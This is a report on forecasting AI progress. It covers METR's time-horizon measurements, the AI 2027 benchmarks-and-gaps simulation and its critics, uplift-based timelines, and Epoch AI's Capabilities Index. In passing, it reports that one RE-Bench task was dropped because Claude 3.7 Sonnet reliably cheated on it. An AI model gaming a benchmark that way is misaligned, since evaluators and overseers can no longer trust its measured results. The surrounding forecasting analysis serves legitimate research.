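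**A few tasks can change the result.** METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private so that developers can't train on them. Excluding the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over seven, almost entirely because the model did so well on a handful of public RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems, and METR thinks the scores are genuine. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that when the estimate was 14.5 hours, adding or removing a single task could have moved it to something like eight or 20 hours.

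METR responds to these problems by saying that reasonable changes to the analysis mostly lower the recent 50% horizons but keep them inside the published confidence intervals, which are very wide. It considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the statistics. The statistical problems have a fairly small effect on forecast dates. Cutting Opus 4.6's horizon by 40% removes about three quarters of a doubling, which delays the forecast date by a little over three months at the recent rate.

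**Horizons differ between fields.** When METR looked beyond software, it found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If a model's horizon in some field is a hundred times shorter than in software and both double every 131 days, the field will reach any given horizon about 29 months after software does. A forecaster therefore can't apply a horizon from METR's chart to law or biology, and AI may not be able to do a job that combines several kinds of work until it can do the last of them. METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate jobs in general, partly because most jobs involve other people and results that no computer can score.

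### When models outgrow the tasks

As METR's task set saturates, the estimated horizons become more and more uncertain, whereas ordinary benchmark scores level off. Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time requires both shorter and longer tasks. If a model can do most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to show where its success rate drops. The upper limit of the horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 was 66 hours, more than twice the length of any task in the set.

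METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded task set as nearly saturated weeks after its release. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. Longer tasks would help, but Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour. Many experienced programmers would also have to give up their jobs for a month to take part.

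In November 2026, METR released new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new tasks take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

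Two of the new tasks show what METR means by judgment. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff scored the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, although METR called Claude Opus 5.5's level "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Ratings like these can show improvement, but a forecaster can't extrapolate them to a date as they can a trend measured in hours.

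Some forecasters estimate long horizons without timing people on tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique from the same month, describes a rule of thumb that a gain of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponds to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, used a similar index from Anthropic to estimate that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Such a figure assumes that the relationship between the index and the horizon holds beyond the range where METR measured it, so it can't serve as an independent check on METR's trend.

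### Measuring more than time

Two tasks that each take a person two hours can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. One might come with complete instructions and an automatic check, while the other has a vague goal and a result that people have to judge. A test made up mostly of the first kind will overstate the horizon for work in general. When OpenAI gave its agents research tasks, they succeeded at 79% of those that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. These tasks may also have differed in length, but the gap suggests that the kind of work matters a great deal.

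In August 2026, researchers proposed recording several attributes of each task, not just how long it takes a human. They argue that a good attribute for forecasting is measurable before AI can do the task, is easy to understand, has a steady trend, and explains most of what makes a task hard. Human time has done well on the first three criteria, though it gets harder to measure as tasks get longer. Their main doubt is whether it explains most of the difficulty, because a vague task may be harder than a clear one of the same length.

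An attribute that seems sensible can still be a poor predictor. In SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of real freelance programming jobs with the prices that clients paid, price had surprisingly little to do with difficulty. The researchers would therefore record a range of attributes, including labor cost, the time the work takes in a real workplace, the value of the result, and how much information a person had to supply when working on the task with AI. They would then check which of these predict success, and examine the tasks where the prediction was wrong to find out what else to record.

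Using many attributes makes a forecast harder to check. Most people have some idea of how many tasks in their own job take two hours, and can notice if a test leaves out an important kind, but nobody has a similar sense of a combination of eight attributes. Fitting a trend to many attributes also makes it easier to find a pattern that happens to match past models but fails for the next one.

If forecasters want a single main number, the proposal's preferred measure is the combined cost of the human and AI labor needed to complete a task. The people doing tasks for comparison could then use AI as they normally do, which matters because it has become hard to find programmers willing to do long tasks without it. Measuring cost also works for projects with several workers, and it gives an expert's hour more weight than a beginner's.

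A scale based on cost shifts as AI labor gets cheaper. Suppose a task now takes ten hours of human work at $100 an hour and $200 of AI use, for a total of $1,200. If next year's AI reduces that to two hours of human work and $50 of AI use, the total falls to $250. The task would look much easier on the scale, although it hasn't changed. The researchers suggest keeping separate sets of tasks, for example one with costs from the second quarter of 2026 and another with costs from the first quarter of 2027. Each set would have a fixed scale, but forecasters would have to connect the sets to get a long trend, much as they now have to connect an old benchmark to its harder replacement.

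METR has tried a different measure based on cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an AI agent achieve the same improvement for the same money. The agent is better value on smaller budgets and people on larger ones. METR's test case was a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates to calculate that each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. Much of that time went into ideas that failed, which the length of a finished solution wouldn't show.

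Six models then tried to improve on a recent record, with up to $10,000 per run to cover computing and the cost of running the model. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. Unlike a pass-or-fail test, the measure counts partial improvement and includes the cost of failed experiments. But METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and two models with nonzero results on one contest are too few to fit a trend.

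## How do forecasters get from test tasks to the event they care about?

AI will probably do the tasks on a test well before it can do the job those tasks represent, so a forecaster has to estimate the delay. In the December 2024 discussion on LessWrong, Lifland proposed a "benchmarks and gaps" argument, which lists everything the test leaves out and estimates how long AI will take to master each item. He was forecasting when algorithmic progress (the discovery of better methods for building and training AI) would speed up roughly fivefold.

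*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published with *AI 2027*, turns the argument into a simulation. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch added their own estimates. The method has five steps: define the target, predict when AI will saturate a benchmark, list the remaining gaps, estimate how long each will take to close, and adjust for the help AI gives researchers along the way.

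### From RE-Bench to a superhuman coder

The target in the 2025 version is a "superhuman coder". A company with one can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, and each agent finishes coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The system doesn't have to decide which experiments to run. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times faster, and Jurkovic's was 5.5 times, so the new target is close to the original one or somewhat beyond it.

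The benchmark is RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems that METR also uses for its time horizons. Lifland and Jurkovic dropped two of its seven tasks, one because models could succeed by luck and the other because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. On the remaining five, the median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, and the best model scored about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic set saturation at 1.5, roughly the average score they expected from the best human. An S-shaped curve fitted to past record scores reached 1.5 in 2026. They then used their judgment to widen the range of dates, and Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

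Next, the forecaster adds up the times AI would take to cross each gap, measured in months of AI progress at the 2024 pace. The times can be added because each gap's milestone includes all the earlier ones, so AI has to cross the gaps in order.

| Gap | What AI must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | Month-long coding projects with clear instructions and automatic tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
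| Large codebases | The same in files totaling over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Worse feedback | The same with a vague description and no tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | The same across several projects that affect each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | The same on an AI company's actual projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | The same with 30 times as many workers, each 30 times faster | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
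| Unknown gaps | Whatever else the job turns out to need | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The median total is somewhat higher than these sums because every estimate has a long tail of larger values. For example, Lifland's 80% interval for worse feedback runs from 0.8 to 45 months.

The last step converts months of progress into calendar months. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that better algorithms produced half of AI progress in 2024 and more computing power produced the other half. If AI makes algorithmic progress five times faster while computing power grows as before, overall progress is three times faster, the average of five and one. At that pace, 42 months of progress would take 14 months. In the simulation, the speedup starts small and grows as AI crosses the gaps. The simulation also slows the growth of computing power and the research workforce from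 about 2028, and subtracts a few months because companies have better models internally than they release.

### Which steps rest on data?

Lifland and Jurkovic had the best data for longer tasks and for cost and speed. For longer tasks, they estimate that a model that saturates RE-Bench has an 80% time horizon of around 2.7 hours and that the required horizon is around 89 hours. The gap is five doublings, or 15 months at about three months each. The simulation raises this to 18 months for Lifland because the doubling time might change. METR's measurements support the doubling time, but both horizons are guesses.

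There is much less evidence for the feedback gap, and the forecasters' estimates of it differ by a factor of six. Lifland started from the fact that agents score higher on RE-Bench if they can make many attempts and keep the best. He guessed how many months of progress it would take to make up for losing this advantage, multiplied that by a guess at how much worse real feedback is, and reduced the result by a guess at how much of the problem AI would already have solved. He then asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the ranges.

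Jurkovic could compare his guess about the gap with data from METR, which had separated its tasks into tidier ones and "messier" ones that are more like real work. On tasks that take a person less than an hour, the best success rate on messy tasks in February 2025 was about 60%, a level models had passed on tidy tasks 15 months earlier. On longer tasks, the delay was seven months. Jurkovic still chose three months, partly because he expected AI that can manage month-long projects to have learned much of what vague tasks require. He may be right, but his estimate is less than half the shorter measured delay, and it rests partly on an argument about AI that did not exist yet.

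Even the better-supported estimates contained mistakes. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a note that Lifland had reasoned wrongly about cost and speed. Correct reasoning from the same data would have given him about 8 or 23 months, depending on the price trend, instead of 6.9 months. They also reported a coding error that overstated AI's help to researchers midway through the simulation (about threefold instead of 1.9-fold in their example) and shifted the median by about nine months.

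The forecast also included a simpler method that extends METR's time-horizon trend without listing gaps. Lifland thought that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on real work, but he set the threshold at ten years on tasks like METR's, mostly to allow for what those tasks leave out. His 80% interval for that threshold ran from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's threshold was six weeks. With the list of gaps, a critic can at least dispute one estimate at a time, and Lifland gave that method more weight for reasons like this.

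### Passing a test and doing the work

METR's *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025) compared automatic scoring with human review on 18 real tasks from large open-source software projects. Code written by an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but reviewers found none of the passing code good enough to use without changes. The usual problems were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code. A programmer could fix most of these, so they don't suggest that the agent lacked some deep ability, but they show that work can pass automatic scoring without being ready to use.

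The amount of help a test gives also matters. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covers tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or planning a patient's care. Each task comes with instructions and the necessary files, and experts compare the result with a professional's without knowing which is which. They judged the best model's work to be at least as good as the professional's nearly half the time. A few weeks later, in *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, including animation, architecture and game design. The best agent completed only 2.5% of them to a standard a client would accept.

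These results are over a year old and newer models are far more capable, so they are useful mainly for the contrast between the two tests. The tests cover different kinds of work, and the freelance projects are longer and often require a model to check images, video or sound. Even so, a forecaster who had used only one of them in late 2025 would have thought AI was either about level with professionals or far behind them, depending on the test.

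In the July 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, described earlier, agents did all the engineering for two research questions but did not produce a paper the reviewers would accept. The agents had crossed several of Lifland's gaps in that setting, since they worked for days without supplied tests. They failed on judgment and persistence, which are closest to the feedback gap and the unknown gaps. If this result is typical, forecasters should expect the last items on the list to account for more of the delay than Lifland and Jurkovic allowed.

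### The dates and the criticism

In April 2025, Lifland's median from the gaps method was December 2028. A month later he moved it to March 2030, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2095, mainly because he had improved how the method handled diminishing returns to research. Jurkovic's median was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032.

*AI 2027* has the superhuman coder arriving in 2027 because that was among the most likely single years, not because it was the median. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's pace was also close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

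The best-known criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. Much of it concerns a scenario, which Lifland gave a 45% probability, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes about 4.1 and the third about 3.6. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite by then. The starting horizon and the required horizon therefore hardly matter. When someone reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

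Titotal accepted that such a curve could be a reasonable approximation over a short period, but found no good evidence for this one. In support of the curve, Lifland and Jurkovic had written that companies now release models sooner after training them, and that allowing for this would make the trend bend upward more. Titotal showed that this adjustment would have the opposite effect, because if older models had waited longer for release, the true growth rate was slower than it appears on the chart.

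*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* thanks titotal for finding some mistakes but rejects most of the criticisms and denies that the problems made the model bad. The forecasters had already withdrawn the argument about release dates and paid titotal a $500 reward. Their May update made accelerating growth more likely at long horizons than at short ones. This partly answers the objection about nanoseconds, because an AI system with almost no ability to do tasks would no longer get the same chance of rapid acceleration as one that can work for a week.

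The authors also agreed with Titotal that the gaps method's date for saturating RE-Bench didn't fit their own time-horizon trend. They said that perhaps RE-Bench should not be in the model at all, since they had chosen it before METR published its time horizons. Without it, the method would start from METR's trend and add a list of estimated delays.

Other critics attacked the list. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* accepts the forecast for saturating RE-Bench but argues that an AI able to do so might still be very far from replacing engineers at a company. According to *Comments on AI 2027*, the method has a poor record because people are bad at judging what a task requires, so they discover new gaps after AI has crossed the old ones. The reply was that earlier benchmarks were more obviously remote from the real goal, though people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play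 chess well.

The critics have a good point. The method allows 5.5 months for unknown gaps, but nobody can estimate the size of those gaps from the known ones. Lifland didn't trust this allowance either. His overall median in April 2025 was 2030, over a year later than the model's, and he has since said he was glad to have added time for unknown problems.

### The AI Futures Model

At the end of 2025, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project replaced the simulation with the AI Futures Model. Its main early milestone is an "Automated Coder", a somewhat weaker system than the superhuman coder. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

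The new model drops the list of gaps and instead tracks effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted upward for better algorithms. It estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. At first, this estimate relied only on time horizons. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticized that version as too sensitive to one of its 33 parameters, which sets whether doublings of the horizon get easier. Changing that parameter could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters, but it forecasts a later milestone, the automation of nearly all AI research, so the two models' dates are not directly comparable.

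By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project agreed that time horizons were a weak basis. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) notes that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. The authors now prefer to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. In the simplest version, the time until an Automated Coder is

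*d* × log₂[(*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)]

where *u* is the uplift today, *U* is the uplift at which the milestone arrives, and *d* is the time in which the uplift minus 1 doubles. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 today, 20 at the milestone and a doubling time of five months. The quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from the summer of 2026, that gives spring 2028.

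With this approach, the forecaster doesn't have to name the gaps or estimate them one by one. Engineers at work already face vague instructions, huge codebases and whatever else a benchmark leaves out, so a measurement of how much faster they work with AI reflects all of it. But the forecast depends on knowing how much AI helps today, and estimates differ widely. The table applies Kokotajlo's threshold of 20 to a range of starting points.

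| Uplift today | If it doubles every 3.5 months | If it doubles every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 31 months | 44 months |
| 1.2 | 23 months | 33 months |
| 2 | 15 months | 21 months |
| 4 | 9 months | 13 months |

The lowest starting point is Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, which comes from a METR experiment. The highest is the average answer in a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026. Seven months earlier the survey average had been 1.25, and the rise since then would imply a doubling time of two months. The authors lengthened this to 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model was ahead of the company's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

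The full model adds growth in computing power, AI's contribution to research, and a gradual shortening of the doubling time as AI takes over the last coding tasks. The authors also give an alternative based on revenue. The leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so they guess the revenue that would correspond to an Automated Coder and extend the line.

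Kokotajlo was struck that he got about the same date from time horizons, uplift and revenue. This agreement is weaker support than it looks because the same person guessed the inputs for all three, and all three rely on the same assumptions about future computing power and algorithms. The authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased toward inputs that confirmed their views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs.

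In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The mid-2026 update shortened the group's timelines slightly. With the inputs of Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, the model gave a 70% chance by January 2030, which he reduced to 60% to allow for factors the model omits. These forecasts all now assume that companies go as fast as the technology permits, so anyone who expects governments or the companies themselves to slow things down would forecast a later date.

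### How much does AI speed up engineers?

The most careful evidence on uplift comes from METR, starting with *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). METR recruited 16 programmers to do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%.

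METR's follow-up found that AI now made programmers faster, with an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that METR thought these numbers were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to join a study that might require them to work without it. Models have also improved since the follow-up. The true uplift at AI companies in mid-2026 may well have been near Kokotajlo's 2, but the experiments don't establish this. The first trial is also a strong reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate their own uplift.

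If people exaggerate uplift by the same factor every time, a survey can still show roughly how fast uplift is growing. Kokotajlo relies on this. But enthusiasm for AI may have grown during those seven months, in which case the survey would overstate the growth as well.

Google DeepMind gave a more cautious account of its own work in October 2026, which Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company found no significant speedup in its AI progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and investment.

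The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of how close a company is to an Automated Coder. The 88% figure counts changes rather than hours, so a person who types one sentence of guidance counts as contributing, as does a person who rewrites half the code. The figure could stay the same even if human effort fell by 90%.

At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). This is hard to reconcile with the October report. AI's contribution may have grown in the meantime, or he may have meant that progress would have slowed without it. A forecaster would need a number to choose between these explanations,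 and his description doesn't include one.

### The parts AI doesn't speed up

Benson-Tilsen thinks that even a very large uplift in some kinds of research work would speed up research as a whole only a little. He compares research to a computer program that spends 50% of its time on part A, 25% on part B and 25% on part C. If a programmer cuts A to 1% of the program's original running time, the total falls to 51%, so the program runs about twice as fast. Cutting A further, to 0.1%, only lowers the total from 51% to 50.1%.

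In general, if AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1/(1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) times faster.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share becomes 10 times faster | 50 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |

Lifland's original target of a fivefold speedup therefore requires AI to help with more than 80% of the work, however good it is at the part it can do. Benson-Tilsen asks whether AI gives significant and ever-growing help with *all* aspects of AI research, including the slow work of coming up with really new ideas. If it doesn't, a superhuman coder could arrive on schedule without leading to the explosion in research that makes such a coder important.

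The calculation is probably too pessimistic because it treats the amount of each kind of work as fixed. A researcher who now spends a day deciding which of two experiments is worth coding could instead have AI code both, replacing some of the thinking with engineering. Lifland and Jurkovic also expected the first superhuman coder to choose experiments at least as well as a typical researcher, so it would speed up some of parts B and C too.

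But running both experiments takes twice the computing power. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that each employee had been replaced by 30 digital copies who thought 30 times faster. Their answers suggested that computing power for experiments would probably hold back progress even with 900 times as much intellectual labor. Lifland and Jurkovic made a similar allowance when they guessed that a 50% gain in researchers' productivity might speed up algorithmic progress by only 15%.

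Benson-Tilsen's percentages are illustrative. He has not measured how AI researchers spend their time, so his figures can't establish that the limit is a factor of two rather than ten. His example does show that forecasters need to estimate separately how much of research is coding before they can turn a forecast of automated coding into a forecast of faster AI progress.

### Are gaps concepts under another name?

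Forecasters who list gaps concede part of the concept-based forecaster's case. A forecaster who adds 18 months for worse feedback believes that two systems with the same RE-Bench score can differ in an ability the benchmark doesn't measure, and that when AI can do the job depends on this ability. Kokotajlo had said much the same when he allowed that new concepts could be another gap on the list.

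Most of the items are still ordinary kinds of work. People can test an AI on a vague assignment or half a million lines of code without a theory of how it thinks. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged that no existing benchmark could settle whether AI had crossed the gaps they described, but somebody could build one. Benson-Tilsen wants to know whether a model's grasp of an idea began with the model, and it is much harder to design a test for that.

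The list omits new ideas because the target is a superhuman coder, which only has to carry out other people's experiments. New ideas become relevant when the forecast moves on to faster research. For that step, the AI Futures Model requires estimates of "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, and of how quickly AI acquires it. A forthcoming test from P-Zero Research led Lifland to raise his estimate of that speed from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale. In early results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. Benson-Tilsen would say that such a test is likely to mislead because its answers are checkable.

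The two sides disagree most about what it takes to cross a gap. Measuring a gap in months at the 2024 pace assumes that the general progress that raises benchmark scores will eventually cross the gap too. Benson-Tilsen expects some gaps to stay open until somebody has an insight, in which case more months of ordinary progress won't help. Lifland wrote in the 2024 discussion that if AGI needs a new paradigm, it might be better to look at how often paradigm shifts have happened for a given amount of research. He gave that method some weight, but would still have estimated the gaps if he had to choose one method.

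## How does a forecast from a benchmark average work?

A forecaster first combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, then extends that score's trend. A plain average is inadequate because not every model takes every test and some tests become too easy.

Testers usually run a model on whichever benchmarks interest them at the time, so models released a few years apart may have few tests in common. Suppose an older model scores 73% on an easy test and 27% on a hard one, while a newer model takes only the hard test and scores 50%. Both average 50%, although the newer model did far better on the one test they share.

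Averaging only the shared tests would avoid this mistake, but a test separates models only when their scores are neither near zero nor near perfect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though GPT-2 was much better. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of what ambiguous words refer to. An average over saturated tests like WinoGrande would level off even if models kept improving.

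### Joining the tests

Ho and Denain work at Epoch AI, and two of their co-authors at Google DeepMind. Their method resembles item response theory, the family of statistical models that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. It puts models and benchmarks on one scale:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model *m*, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses for time horizons. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%.

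The two models above show how this puts both tests on one scale. In this example, both tests have a slope of 1, and the easy test's difficulty is set to 0. The older model scored 73% on the easy test, so its capability is 1, since σ(1) is 0.73. It scored 27% on the hard test, and σ(−1) is 0.27, so that test's difficulty is one unit above the model's capability, at 2. The newer model scored 50% on the hard test, so its capability is also 2.

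The newer model is therefore one unit ahead, and the formula predicts that it would score σ(2), or 88%, on the easy test it never took. This works because the older model took both tests, so its scores show how far apart they are in difficulty. A third test could be added to the scale in the same way if either model had taken it.

The assumption about slopes affects the answer. If the hard test had a slope of 2, its difficulty and the newer model's capability would both be 1.5, and the newer model's lead would be half as large. Three scores aren't enough to work out the slope too, but four would be just enough if the newer model also took the easy test.

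Real data contain many more scores than unknowns, and no set of values fits them all exactly. Ho and colleagues choose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared errors, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The computation takes a few seconds. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, after dropping models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. A complete table would have 6,802 scores, so about four fifths were missing.

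### Choosing a zero and a unit

Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale for capability and difficulty. If you add 10 to every capability and every difficulty, the differences between them stay the same, and so do all the predicted scores. The predictions also stay the same if you double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope. So somebody has to choose where zero is and how large a unit is, as with a temperature scale.

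Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Because the zero is a convention, only the differences between scores are meaningful, and GPT-5 isn't 66% more capable than GPT-4 in any useful sense. The estimates changed very little when the researchers used other benchmarks to set the scale.

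### The forecast for October 2028

Ho and colleagues measured the trend using models that set a new record when they came out. Since 2023, the record had risen by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), so a year's progress is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The formula doesn't use dates or computing power, so the method doesn't force capabilities to rise steadily. The trend also doesn't depend on a few particular benchmarks. When the researchers repeated the analysis 100 times, leaving out a random selection of benchmarks each time, the median trend was 0.54 units a year.

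The forecast extends this line. Three years at 0.55 units a year adds 1.65 units, and the paper forecasts a record score of around 4.4 in October 2028. Adding 1.65 to GPT-5's score gives 4.3, and an appendix uses 4.5. The choice of starting year changes the forecast more. When the researchers included the sparse data from 2019 to 2022, the trend fell to 0.42 units a year and the forecast to 3.8.

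They call the forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend. By comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, they estimated how much capability rises with training compute, and attributed the rest of the improvement to better algorithms. Algorithms alone added about 0.3 units a year, though this estimate is very uncertain, with a range of roughly 0.1 to 0.5. If companies stopped increasing training compute but algorithms kept improving at 0.3 units a year, the gain of 1.65 units would take five and a half years instead of three. The gain could also come sooner than forecast if AI speeds up AI research.

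### Turning the score into hours

Few people know what a capability of 4.4 would look like, so Ho and colleagues translated the score into METR's time horizons. They fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models that METR had measured, and kept the rest to check it. The result was

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

GPT-5's capability of 2.65 gives exp(5.20), or about 181. The unit must be minutes, since METR's estimate at the time was 137 minutes. The formula's result was about a third higher than that estimate, a small error when horizons differ between models by factors of hundreds. Lee's later rounded figure of three hours happens to match the formula.

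The fit has an R² of 0.85, meaning the line accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Individual benchmarks usually did worse. Their median R² was 0.62 among the 18 that could be tested, while the other 20 had too few models in common with METR's data. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, and a high R² is much more likely to occur by chance with so few. SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, had a negative R² even though METR's tasks are mostly about software. It predicted the horizons worse than guessing the average for every model would have.

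The paper's main text gives a doubling time of about five months for the time horizon on this trend, but a footnote gives four. The footnote is right. A gain of 0.55 units in a year multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, which is one doubling every 4.1 months. A doubling time of five months would require a trend of 0.45 units a year, the bottom of the confidence interval. Over three years, using five months instead of 4.1 lowers the predicted horizon by a factor of three.

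Ho and colleagues translate their forecast for October 2028 into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. At 4.5 units, the formula gives about 2,800 hours, which is 17 weeks only if a week has 168 hours. A person working 40 hours a week would need about 70 weeks, so anyone who reads "17 weeks" as four months of full-time work will underestimate the forecast by a factor of about four.

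The formula is exponential, so small differences in the score also produce large differences in the horizon. Each additional unit of score multiplies the horizon by 40. If the record reaches only 3.8, as the longer data series suggests, the formula gives about 210 hours, or five working weeks instead of 70 working weeks. Both figures come from extending the fitted line far beyond METR's measurements.

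### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies this approach to new data in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index uses the same formula, rescaled to give 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. These two models were 0.84 units apart in the original paper, so one of the paper's units is about 24 ECI points.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index now also uses Bayesian modeling, which produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best fit. The two models that define the scale have fixed scores, so they have no range. On the same page, WeirdML (a set of unusual machine learning problems) and the first version of ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. At the recent rate of progress, the best models would take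 two and a half years to make that gain on WeirdML and less than one year on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales the raw scores so that random guessing counts as 0% and the best possible result counts as 100%. On a test with four options per question, a raw score of 70% becomes 60%. An early version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of its easier problems, so a raw score of 40% on those problems becomes 70%. When a model has been tested under different settings, such as how long it may reason, Epoch AI uses its best result on each benchmark.

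The table gives scores for some of the models that set a record on release, from data that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
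| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

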